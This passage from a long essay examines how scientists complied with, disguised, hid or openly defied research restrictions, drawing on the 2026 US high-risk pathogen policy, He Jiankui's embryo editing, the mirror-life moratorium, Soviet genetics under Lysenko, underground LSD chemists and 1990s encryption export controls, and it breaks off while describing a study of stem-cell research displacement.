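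The US Government finally issued the policy in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. The policy also forbids funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

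Enforcement starts with the scientists, who must state in writing whether their own proposals fall under the policy. A new review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Universities that take federal money must also report relevant work that someone else pays for. But the US Government concedes that stopping all such research by Americans would take new legislation, so a privately funded laboratory can still do it lawfully. The prohibition also does not cover designing a dangerous virus on a computer, unless a listed foreign entity is involved.

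NIH said in its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own detailed rules, which were due on 17 November. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the projects as paused and listed no such rules. By then, some researchers had been waiting for almost a year and a half. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the pause covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

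Many of the people affected think the policy is a mistake. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, thought agencies might apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

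Vague rules make compliance hard to measure. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explained that the older rules relied on a list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy depends on the possible consequences of an experiment. Two honest virologists could disagree about whether the new policy forbids a particular study. If one goes ahead and the other gives up, neither is defying the government, but a critic could say that the first violated the policy and that the policy went too far in stopping the second.

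### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

By 2018 scientists could change a gene in a human embryo fairly cheaply, and Chinese, American and British teams had done so in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. In China, health regulations from 2003 barred fertility clinics from altering embryos' genes, and separate guidelines barred implanting embryos used for research, but neither carried a criminal penalty. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies took a slightly softer position, saying that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions.

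Thousands of fertility clinics had much of the necessary equipment, and the editing method was public. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist broke with his peers and used the method to produce children. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child in 2019.

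Several scientists in the United States, where He Jiankui had trained, knew about his plans or about the pregnancy. They included Stephen Quake, his former adviser at Stanford, and Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies and told him by email that he disapproved. Some urged him to stop or to get proper ethical approval. Joy had wanted scientists to be willing to report one another, but none of these scientists made the project public, even though they were well informed and had no stake in its success. Stanford later cleared Quake and two colleagues of wrongdoing.

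The story broke on 25 November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found an entry for the trial in a Chinese registry. He Jiankui would have revealed it himself within days. He had already recorded videos announcing the births, given interviews to the Associated Press and hired a publicist, and he was about to speak at a summit on gene editing in Hong Kong.

He Jiankui said he wanted to spare children from HIV and its stigma, and that he was proud of what he had done. The Shenzhen court that tried him said he had been chasing fame and profit. He may well have wanted all of these. Unlike an ideologically motivated researcher who would work without approval, he seems to have expected applause, but colleagues around the world condemned him.

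In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It found that his team had forged ethics documents and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the men with HIV. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison. Eighteen scientists, including Paul Berg, had meanwhile called for a worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies.

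After his release from prison in April 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos to protect people against Alzheimer's disease. He planned to start with mice and with human embryos that could not develop, and said he would not start a pregnancy. His return to the field he was imprisoned for fits Nagin's findings on reoffending, but his proposal, at least as written, stayed within the law. He had less need to break the law to see embryo editing advance, since American start-ups were soon openly raising money for it.

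Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, seemed likely to be next. In June 2019 he told the journal *Nature* that he planned to implant edited embryos and was crazy enough to do it. He first intended to target the same gene as He Jiankui, then switched to a gene that causes deafness and began talking to deaf couples. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov said he would not go ahead without official permission. He edited some eggs in the laboratory but has never reported a pregnancy. He had announced his plans more boldly than most scientists would, yet the ministry's disapproval was apparently enough to hold him back. The couples were also hesitant, and he could not proceed without one.

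The twins became known within weeks because their creator wanted publicity. A different Chinese case took much longer to surface. In July 2026, *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a leading medical university was investigating the death of a girl in an experimental trial. She was six and had died the year before, after treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life, according to *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (CBS News, 2026). The trial treated a patient, so the rules on embryos did not apply. But if a death at a major institution can stay out of the news for that long, a breach that hurt nobody could too.

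### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror-image forms, which may lead to better medicines. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium.

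In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror organisms and asked researchers not to create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The request does not cover most work on individual mirror molecules. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* described how scientists in other countries then took up the question.

At least one signatory, the University of Minnesota synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped when she learned of the risks. Another, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Even so, Ireland found that preventing it was proving harder than one might expect.

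Scientists disagree about which mirror-life research to restrict. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some are pushing to ban the research or restrict it heavily. Others reply that a mirror organism is too remote to legislate about and that broad rules would also restrict useful chemistry. They disagree most sharply about the mirror ribosome, the machine a cell would need to make mirror proteins. It could produce new drugs in bulk, but it would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

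The US policy of July 2026 denies federal money for creating mirror organisms, but as of September Huxiu reported that no government had outlawed the research. Nobody is known to have defied the scientists' request, which isn't surprising, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) puts that perhaps ten to thirty years away. The biologists of 1974 gave up experiments they could have done the following week, whereas most supporters of the mirror-life halt have given up something that neither they nor their rivals can do yet. Their willingness to hold back will really be tested when the last steps toward a mirror bacterium look easy.

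### What compliance depended on

In the two halts with the best records of compliance, in 1974 and 2012, few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another and reviewed one another's papers. A researcher who cheated would have had trouble publishing the result without colleagues noticing when the work was done. The people who called for each halt included researchers who would otherwise have done the experiments. They were worried about the work, or at least about how the public would react if they carried on, and they could tell sceptical colleagues that they were making the same sacrifice.

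Both halts were also short. A doctoral student can work on something else for seven months, but not for ten years. The virologists' planned 60-day halt lasted a year without any known defections, so a halt can run somewhat longer than planned. The UCSF breach came almost three years after the original appeal, when cloning insulin had become a race and many biologists saw the remaining rules as paperwork. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but a long ban would probably have to rely less on goodwill and more on enforcement.

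Withholding funding can stop even researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. The 2014 and 2025 funding pauses held back virologists who disagreed with them, most of whom had no other funder of similar size. But this method fails with anyone who can raise the money themselves. Embryo editing was cheap enough for He Jiankui to do so. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money for his project himself and had deliberately avoided oversight.

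These conditions usually came together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. He Jiankui's case comes closest to separating them. The technique was cheap and widely known, the restriction had no end date, and the penalties were weak, yet only one group is known to have gone ahead. Perhaps shared disapproval restrains researchers more than the other conditions do. Or perhaps few scientists saw much to gain, since parents can usually avoid passing on HIV and most genetic diseases by other means. The same disapproval would be harder to sustain against a technology that promised its makers enormous wealth.

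All of this rests on counting the breaches that became public. Suppose that each breach has a probability *d* of coming to light, independently of the others. The chance that *n* breaches all stay hidden is then

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* is one half, five breaches would all stay hidden only about 3 percent of the time, so a clean record would be strong evidence that there were fewer than five. If *d* is one fifth, they would all stay hidden about 33 percent of the time, and a clean record would be much weaker evidence. Nobody knows the value of *d* for any of these halts.

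The known breaches give reason to fear that few breaches are detected. Reporters exposed both the UCSF team and He Jiankui, who had drawn attention to themselves by seeking credit for a first. People around them had known for months and kept quiet. Someone who wanted no credit would have been much harder to find, and ideologically motivated researchers are more likely than most to forgo credit.

More than fifty years have passed since the 1974 appeal, the oldest case, so a retired biologist could now admit to a forbidden experiment with little risk and perhaps with some pride. The lack of such confessions makes widespread cheating unlikely, although it can't rule out a few people who tried something, got no result and forgot about it.

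A few secret experiments would be enough to support the fear that a ban leaves dangerous work in careless hands, because an experiment nobody hears about can still cause an accident. They would be weaker evidence that a ban buys little delay, because unpublished results do little to speed up a field. If a handful of biologists did cheat in 1974, they hardly sped up genetic engineering.

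## Continuing at home in disguise, in secret or in open defiance

The biologists who paused in 1974 could expect to resume before long. Researchers who face a restriction with no end date, and who can't or won't leave the country, have to give up or find a way to continue. They can disguise the work by doing it in plain view under another name or inside a project the authorities like, keep its existence secret, or defy the authorities in public and try to get the rule changed.

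After 1948, Soviet geneticists mostly disguised their work and kept a remnant of their field alive. American LSD makers worked in secret and kept the drug on sale. The programmers who spread strong encryption in the 1990s openly defied government restrictions and got them relaxed.

### Disguise: Soviet genetics after 1948

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s, and its leading figure was Nikolai Vavilov. His opponent, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, denied that genes exist and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, and Lysenko promised one in two or three. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains that Lysenko's promise appealed to a government whose farm policies had helped cause a famine. The police arrested Vavilov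 in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Even then, other geneticists went on teaching, experimenting and criticising Lysenko.

That ended with a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy, of which Lysenko was president, from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko revealed that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his opening speech, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the Party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, who studied chemicals that cause mutations, did not recant. The Party expelled him, and it took him about ten years to get back into science.

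The state employed practically every scientist, so it could enforce the ban through dismissals without passing a criminal law against genetics. On 23 August the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. That autumn 127 teachers lost their jobs, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people eventually lost a job or a senior position. Officials also destroyed textbooks and collections of mutant strains, and geneticists could not rebuild the strains from memory.

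Most geneticists stopped doing genetics. In Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a biologist who joined the revived field as a student in 1958 recalls that one older geneticist had managed a state farm and another had played the piano for a living. Nikolai Dubinin, the informal leader of the remaining geneticists, had spent years at a forestry institute.

#### Who provided the cover

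Plant breeders could disguise their work most easily, because they could use genetics and describe the results in Lysenko's vocabulary. At the 1948 meeting, Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, credited Lysenko's school with a rust-resistant wheat that he himself had bred by genetic methods. The government needed wheat and had little reason to look into how he had bred it.

According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, the East German plant geneticist Hans Stubbe used apparent support for Lysenko as cover for testing his claims. Stubbe said that Lysenko was bound to be right but that the rest of the world needed more facts to be convinced. He and his colleagues then repeated Lysenko's experiments with careful controls, and the results consistently contradicted Lysenko's claims.

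Geneticists doing more basic research needed protectors, and they found them among the physicists. The Party had considered condemning quantum physics and relativity as it had genetics, and dropped the idea only because it needed nuclear weapons. Physicists therefore had unusual freedom, and they also had a respectable question for geneticists to work on, which was how radiation affects heredity. *The push-back against state interference in science* describes how scientists set up laboratories for genetics and molecular biology under cover of nuclear physics and other projects the leadership respected.

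Most of this cover came late. Borinskaya and colleagues date the genetics laboratories in physics institutes to 1956 and 1957, after Stalin's death and an open protest, the "Letter of three hundred". Three biologists wrote the letter in 1955 and collected more than 300 signatures. The signatories, who included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, demanded an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but remained an adviser to the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In the harshest years, from 1948 to about 1954, disguise seems to have saved very little beyond practical breeding. The field began to recover when people the government needed too much to arrest protested in public.

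In 1957 the Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, about 2,800 kilometres east of Moscow. Its sponsor put "cytology", the study of cells, first in the name because the word was less familiar. Lysenko's supporters recognised the disguise immediately. According to a recollection in Science First Hand, the plaque marking the site of the future building disappeared after Khrushchev's first visit, and one for an institute of catalysis took its place. Builders didn't start on the geneticists' main building until 1960, on a different site. The name fooled nobody important, but it let sympathetic officials support genetics without openly contradicting Khrushchev.

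#### Belyaev's foxes

The institute's best-known work is the fox experiment of Dmitri Belyaev, who became its director in 1959 after Khrushchev had Dubinin removed. Belyaev had reason to be careful. The secret police had shot his elder brother, also a geneticist, in 1937, and Belyaev himself lost a senior post at a fur-breeding laboratory in 1948. But fur earned the Soviet Union foreign currency, and calmer foxes are easier to farm, so a fox-breeding project did not have to look like genetics.

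Belyaev wanted to know how wolves had turned into dogs. In each generation he bred only from the foxes friendliest to people. Over 60 years, according to *Being a Dog*, he and his successors recorded physical changes much like those in dogs, and far lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than in unselected foxes. *Fear and Foxes* calls the project "an act of scientific courage" and states that Soviet scientists who contradicted Lysenko in the 1960s risked exile, prison and even execution. That description of the risk seems exaggerated for the 1960s, when Belyaev was running a state institute with "genetics" in its name. It fits the early 1950s better, when he began selecting foxes on a small scale.

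The experiment suited these conditions unusually well. It required foxes, cages, a consistent test of tameness and a lot of patience. Belyaev could do it without the latest foreign journals or equipment, and it didn't matter much that his country had trained hardly any geneticists for a decade.

#### What the field lost

The Novosibirsk staff also bred useful crops. By 1961 they had a sugar beet that yielded 15 percent more per hectare. In 1959 they used gamma rays to produce a mutant wheat, and by 1974 its descendants were growing in six regions of Siberia and the Urals.

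But the ban had made researchers miss a crucial period in genetics. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and Western laboratories worked out the genetic code during the 1960s. At the start of 1958, the Novosibirsk institute had 25 staff, seven of them with a research degree. According to an account in Science First Hand, cytologists, biochemists and physicists shared three rooms, and nobody called themselves a molecular biologist.

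The lack of teaching probably did the most lasting damage. Leningrad State University resumed lectures on genetics in 1955, but the first new textbook didn't appear until 1963. Someone who started university at 18 in the autumn of 1948 would have been 33 by then. Genetics returned to the general curriculum only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. A ban also creates careers for the people who enforce it, and they don't leave when it ends. Even after 1964, Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts and went on training students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

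It's hard to say how many years the ban set Soviet genetics back. It lasted 16 years and its effects lasted longer, but the field had already suffered before 1948. The state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, and then came the war. The delay was also limited to one country. Geneticists elsewhere kept making discoveries that Soviet scientists could later read about, so they caught up faster than they would have after a worldwide ban. The physicists helped because they thought Lysenko was a fraud, so researchers who defied a ban that most other scientists considered sensible could expect much less help.

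### Secrecy: LSD after it was outlawed

Albert Hofmann, a chemist at the Swiss drug company Sandoz, discovered the effects of LSD in 1943. Sandoz supplied it to psychiatrists, who tried it as a treatment for alcoholism, depression and the fear of dying. By the mid-1960s many young Americans were taking it without psychiatric supervision. California outlawed it in 1966, and in 1970 Congress put it in the most tightly restricted class of drugs.

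#### Chemists with a mission

Nick Sand had the kind of motive that a ban doesn't remove. He told an interviewer that during an LSD trip a voice had informed him that his job on this planet was to "make psychedelics and turn on the world". He thought that if everyone took the drug, there might be "a new world of peace and love" (both quoted in his Los Angeles Times obituary, 2017).

Sand's partner was Tim Scully, who had learned to make LSD from Owsley Stanley, the best-known underground chemist of the time. In June 1968 police raided Scully's laboratory in Denver while he was out of town, and he lost all his equipment. According to Erowid, an online archive about psychoactive drugs, Sand then paid for a new laboratory, and in return Scully taught him the process. Scully also insisted that the Brotherhood of Eternal Love, a Californian group that regarded LSD as a sacrament, should distribute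 the product instead of the Hells Angels motorcycle gang.

Their laboratory in Windsor, California, made about four million doses of a brand called Orange Sunshine in 1968 and 1969. Both men cared a lot about purity and consistent doses, so they don't fit Kurzweil's claim that bans leave the work to the least responsible people. Still, buyers had to trust them about what was in the tablets.

In 1974 a court sentenced Scully to 20 years, later reduced to ten, and Sand to 15. Scully had stopped making LSD several years earlier. He served just over three years and went on to a career in computing. Sand, who held nearly the same beliefs, jumped bail and, according to Erowid, set up a new laboratory in Canada, where police arrested him in 1996.

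A later chemist, the American Casey Hardison, received a 20-year sentence in Britain for making LSD and two other psychedelics. The judge said his motive was greed. In *(A Brief History and) Motivation of an Entheogenic Chemist*, Hardison gives a longer list of motives, including love of learning, wanting attention, "because I could", civil disobedience and a wish to wake humanity up. Friends, relatives and professors had warned him that he might go to prison, and he says he was willing to accept that.

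#### The drought after 2000

In November 2000 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) arrested William Leonard Pickard, a drug policy researcher, and Clyde Apperson while they were moving an LSD laboratory from a former missile silo in Kansas. Within two years LSD had become hard to find.

| Year | LSD samples identified by state and local laboratories | DEA arrests for LSD | Final-year high-school students who had used LSD in the past year |
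|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,435 | 162 | 6.6% |
| 2001 | 1,325 | 94 | 6.6% |
| 2002 | 249 | 26 | 3.5% |
| 2003 | 310 | 19 | 1.9% |

The laboratory counts come from a DEA fact sheet, and the other columns from the National Drug Intelligence Center's *LSD Trafficking and Abuse* (2004). Peter Reuter, a drug policy expert at the University of Maryland, told Slate, "This isn't a trend. This is an event."

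DEA says the Kansas case cut the availability of LSD by 95 percent within two years. The laboratory counts fell by 83 percent, but they measure what the police seized and sent for testing, not what was on sale. Some official numbers are harder to believe. In a history of its own work, DEA (2026) states that LSD submissions for one type of analysis fell 98 percent in fiscal year 2001 and that its laboratories received none the year after. But the National Drug Intelligence Center found 1,624 doses in DEA's records for 2002.

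The size of the Kansas operation is also in dispute. The DEA reported seizing 41.3 kilograms of LSD. Pickard (2008), in *International LSD Prevalence*, which he wrote in prison, replies that a DEA technician testified to less than 196 grams. Slate later added a note that the larger figure appeared to be a myth created by the government.

Pickard had an interest in denying that he was the country's main supplier, but his arguments deserve an answer. He points out that LSD use had been declining since 1996, that it didn't rise when the laboratory supposedly started up in 1997, and that by the government's account the laboratory last operated in July 1999. He thinks young people had switched to ecstasy, and that LSD came from so many small laboratories that closing one could hardly matter. Slate raises another possible explanation, which is that fans and dealers lost their meeting places when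 the Grateful Dead stopped touring in 1995 and Phish, whose concerts had taken over that role, stopped in late 2000.

The switch to ecstasy could explain the slow decline of the late 1990s, but it doesn't fit the crash, because ecstasy was declining too. DEA's *National Forensic Laboratory Information System Year 2001 Annual Report* estimated 22,188 ecstasy samples nationwide, and the *Year 2002 Annual Report* estimated 18,382. The Phish tours ended so close to the arrest that dates alone can't separate their effects. Both would have reduced supply, though, and a fall in supply fits the other evidence. Students had not come to see LSD as more dangerous, and users told Slate that a $5 dose now cost up to $20.

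David Nichols, a chemist who spent his career studying LSD, said in io9's *There Really Is An LSD Shortage, And Here's Why* that the drug almost disappeared from the streets immediately after Pickard's arrest. He thought the hard part of making LSD was obtaining a raw material that Western governments watch closely, and that Pickard had found a source.

The arrest probably caused much of the crash. If so, a secret industry with thousands of dealers and millions of customers depended on very few chemists. The DEA had seized only four complete LSD laboratories in its history, and three of those cases involved Pickard and Apperson. We would expect that if there were very few producers, but also if small laboratories almost never got caught.

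The shortage didn't last. LSD samples at state and local laboratories rose to 533 in 2006. Counts that include federal laboratories reached 1,155 in 2011, according to DEA. DEA's *D-Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD)* gives 4,863 for 2020 and 1,233 for 2024, with some 2024 reports still to come. More laboratories now contribute, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but DEA said in March 2025 that availability had risen significantly over the previous decade. Either some chemists had escaped notice or new ones had learned to make LSD.

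#### Making a drug and studying it

All these chemists were making a substance that Hofmann had already discovered, so they knew it could be made, and a chemist who got it right knew within hours of taking it. Even so, Scully had to show Sand in person how to make it.

Hardison attempted something slightly harder when he tried to rescue a batch of material that somebody else had spoiled. He failed repeatedly for months. He couldn't get the right measuring instruments, or the reference samples that require a government licence, so he could only test the result by swallowing it. He believes the method he eventually found might have earned a patent in other circumstances, but no other chemist was in a position to check it.

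Medical research on LSD did much worse than production. It remained legal for scientists with a licence, but stricter rules for drug trials had come in after 1962, Sandoz had stopped supplying the drug in the mid-1960s, and funders didn't want the controversy. American trials had almost ended by the late 1970s. In 2014 Swiss therapists published a small study of LSD for anxiety in seriously ill patients, which io9 described as the first research paper on the drug's therapeutic uses in decades.

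Millions of people took underground LSD in those decades, but their experiences did little to settle whether it helps the sick. A clinical trial needs patients, a comparison group, months of follow-up and doctors willing to sign their names, all of which are very hard to arrange in secret. Informal research is a poor substitute. In 2000 Hardison surveyed people at a conference in Mexico about another psychedelic and published the results in a newsletter. He later admitted that he had written the article while on the drug and forgotten to count himself among the 48 cases, and that nobody had noticed.

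A ban on a technology that nobody has invented yet is a ban on research, so clinical research on LSD is a closer comparison than the drug's manufacture. That research withered even though the law allowed it. Critics of bans often cite illegal drugs as proof that prohibition fails, and they have a good case with LSD manufacture, although two arrests may have disrupted supply for years.

### Defiance: strong encryption

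Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key that is *n* bits long has

2^*n*

possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38, which no computer could search in the lifetime of the universe. Cryptographers call encryption strong when nobody has a practical way to break it.

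The US government never banned research on encryption, and Americans could always use it within the country. But the government pressured academics not to publish and required a licence for exports, which is a dual-use control. It had a serious reason, because the National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign communications and can't do so if everyone encrypts them well.

#### Pressure on academics

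The NSA had few rivals in cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, a system in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient can unlock it. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977 and said MIT would mail readers the full report for free.

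That July, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer had written to the engineers' society behind an upcoming conference, warning as a private citizen that publishing such work might violate arms export laws. MIT stopped mailing out the report for a few months. Two of Hellman's students at Stanford were due to present papers at the conference, but the university's lawyer advised that Hellman speak instead, because a tenured professor would be easier to defend. One of the students, Ralph Merkle, argued in 2000 that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 percent effective.

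Hellman gave the talks and nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the government used a law on secret patents to order George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep silent, but withdrew the order within months after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised the same year that using the arms rules to stop scientists from publishing would be unconstitutional. The NSA then settled for asking cryptographers to show it their papers voluntarily before publication, but by then the central ideas were in libraries worldwide.

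Keeping the main ideas of public-key cryptography secret wouldn't have worked for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found them by 1973 and told nobody outside government until 1997, but academics on another continent discovered them independently about four years after GCHQ did.

#### Zimmermann and the cypherpunks

In 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill declaring that communications companies should ensure the government could read their customers' messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, hurried to finish an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) before the bill could pass. He missed five mortgage payments while writing it, then gave it away. In June a friend posted it on American computer networks, and it soon spread abroad.

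Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the whole program as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into software.

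Zimmermann very nearly fits the definition of an ideologically motivated researcher, since he worked without pay or approval on something he believed the world needed. But he didn't have to invent much, because salaried academics had published RSA 14 years earlier. Like Sand, he spread something that already existed, in his case by writing a program that people could run on a home computer.

He had many sympathisers. In 1992 Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore started a group in the San Francisco area that became known as the cypherpunks. They wanted to protect privacy by building tools instead of asking legislators for help, which Hughes summed up as "Cypherpunks write code." In 1995 Adam Back, a British member of their mailing list, wrote RSA in a few lines of code that fitted on a T-shirt. An American who wore the shirt on a flight to Paris could claim to be exporting arms.

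The joke worked because the risk was small. The cypherpunks mostly used their own names and kept their jobs, and none of the leading figures went to prison over the export rules. Their example is good evidence that committed people will flout a rule that courts and colleagues doubt, but we can't infer much from it about how many would carry on if they faced ten years in prison.

#### Bernstein's lawsuit

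Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that it was a munition and needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one.

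This case ended without a final ruling, though people often describe it as the one that freed encryption. The appeals court withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another federal judge had ruled against Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export on disk the same code that he could legally export in a book. The lawsuits showed the government that it might lose, but the courts never settled whether the export rules were legal.

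Companies objected to the export controls because online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American firms couldn't sell it freely abroad while their competitors could. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. In January 2000 the government gave way and allowed companies to export most encryption products after a single review. People who published their source code online only had to notify the authorities.

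#### What the controls still slowed

The controls did almost nothing to delay research after the 1970s, but they affected what ordinary people used. Companies could generally export encryption only if the key was no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape produced a strong version of its browser for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the weak version in eight days, using about 120 otherwise idle computers. Many Americans had the weak version too, because downloading the strong one meant proving where they lived.

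Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, 15 years after anyone had a legal reason to support the old export-grade encryption, security researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many websites into using it. More than a third of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

The controls did not cause all of the delay in adoption. Even after they ended, encrypted connections did not account for half of web page visits until about 2017. Encryption also cost money, slowed down servers and confused people. In a 1999 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third managed it. My best estimate is that the controls delayed strong encryption by several years in the 1990s for foreign users of mass-market products, and hardly at all for anyone determined to have it. The controls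 partly worked if the government's aim was to keep ordinary foreign traffic readable a little longer.

#### Why the government lost

Cryptographers needed only knowledge and an ordinary computer, so the NSA had no special materials or facilities to cut off. LSD chemists, by contrast, had to buy a raw material that governments could monitor, and Soviet geneticists needed posts, fields and breeding stock that the state owned. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require as little as encryption did.

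The finished program was also free to copy. Making more LSD after the Kansas arrests took skill, time and materials, but arresting Zimmermann wouldn't have removed any existing copies of PGP or made new ones more expensive.

The American government could easily have fined companies, so free copying doesn't explain why it gave up on controlling them. France required people to get permission to use strong encryption until the late 1990s, and large firms had little choice but to comply. American officials faced judges who thought code might be speech, and an industry that could tell Congress how much money it was losing. Both sided with the researchers, partly because few people outside the government thought strong encryption would cause a catastrophe. Soviet geneticists had no independent court to appeal to, and no industry had much to gain from defending LSD research.

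The government also started too late. When Meyer sent his letter in July 1977, Diffie and Hellman's paper had been in print for eight months. The later work of Zimmermann and the cypherpunks depended on research that academics had completed legally and published openly.

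## Moving the work to another country or another funder

Phil Zimmermann stayed in Colorado while his program spread abroad. Researchers who need a laboratory, patients or a test range can't send their work abroad that way, but they may be able to move it to a country that allows it, or stay and find another funder. Often this is legal, so the police can't stop them.

Displacement can be large or small. If a restriction reduces research in one place, then

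*displacement rate* = research gained elsewhere ÷ research lost at home

The lost work stops if the rate is 0, and all of it moves if the rate is 1. The rate is negative if the restriction also discourages research it doesn't cover, and it exceeds 1 if foreign governments see a rival retreating and invest more than the rival gave up. People who say that a ban "just moves the research" are claiming a rate close to 1.

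### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied this question for decades, because people often object that better locks or street lighting only send burglars to the next street. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement showed up in 26 percent of the checks, and in 27 percent crime also fell in places or ways that the measure didn't target. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. In those, when crime did move, less tended to move than was prevented.

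The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite. Most of the evaluations looked for displacement nearby and over short periods, but *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

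The figures show that displacement is not inevitable, but they are a poor guide to how much research would move. Many burglars act on impulse and know only a few neighbourhoods, whereas scientists plan years ahead, have colleagues abroad and are recruited by competing countries. Partial displacement also matters more for research. If one burglary in four moves to the next street, the other three are still prevented, but if one laboratory in four moves abroad and completes the technology, everyone may have to live with it.

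### American stem cell research after 2001

The best measurements for research come from President Bush's August 2001 decision to limit federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and obtaining them normally destroys an embryo. Scientists who made or studied new lines with private or state money had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

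Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that also took off in 1998 but that the policy did not affect. They then tested whether American citations had fallen behind foreign ones by more in stem cells than in RNA interference.

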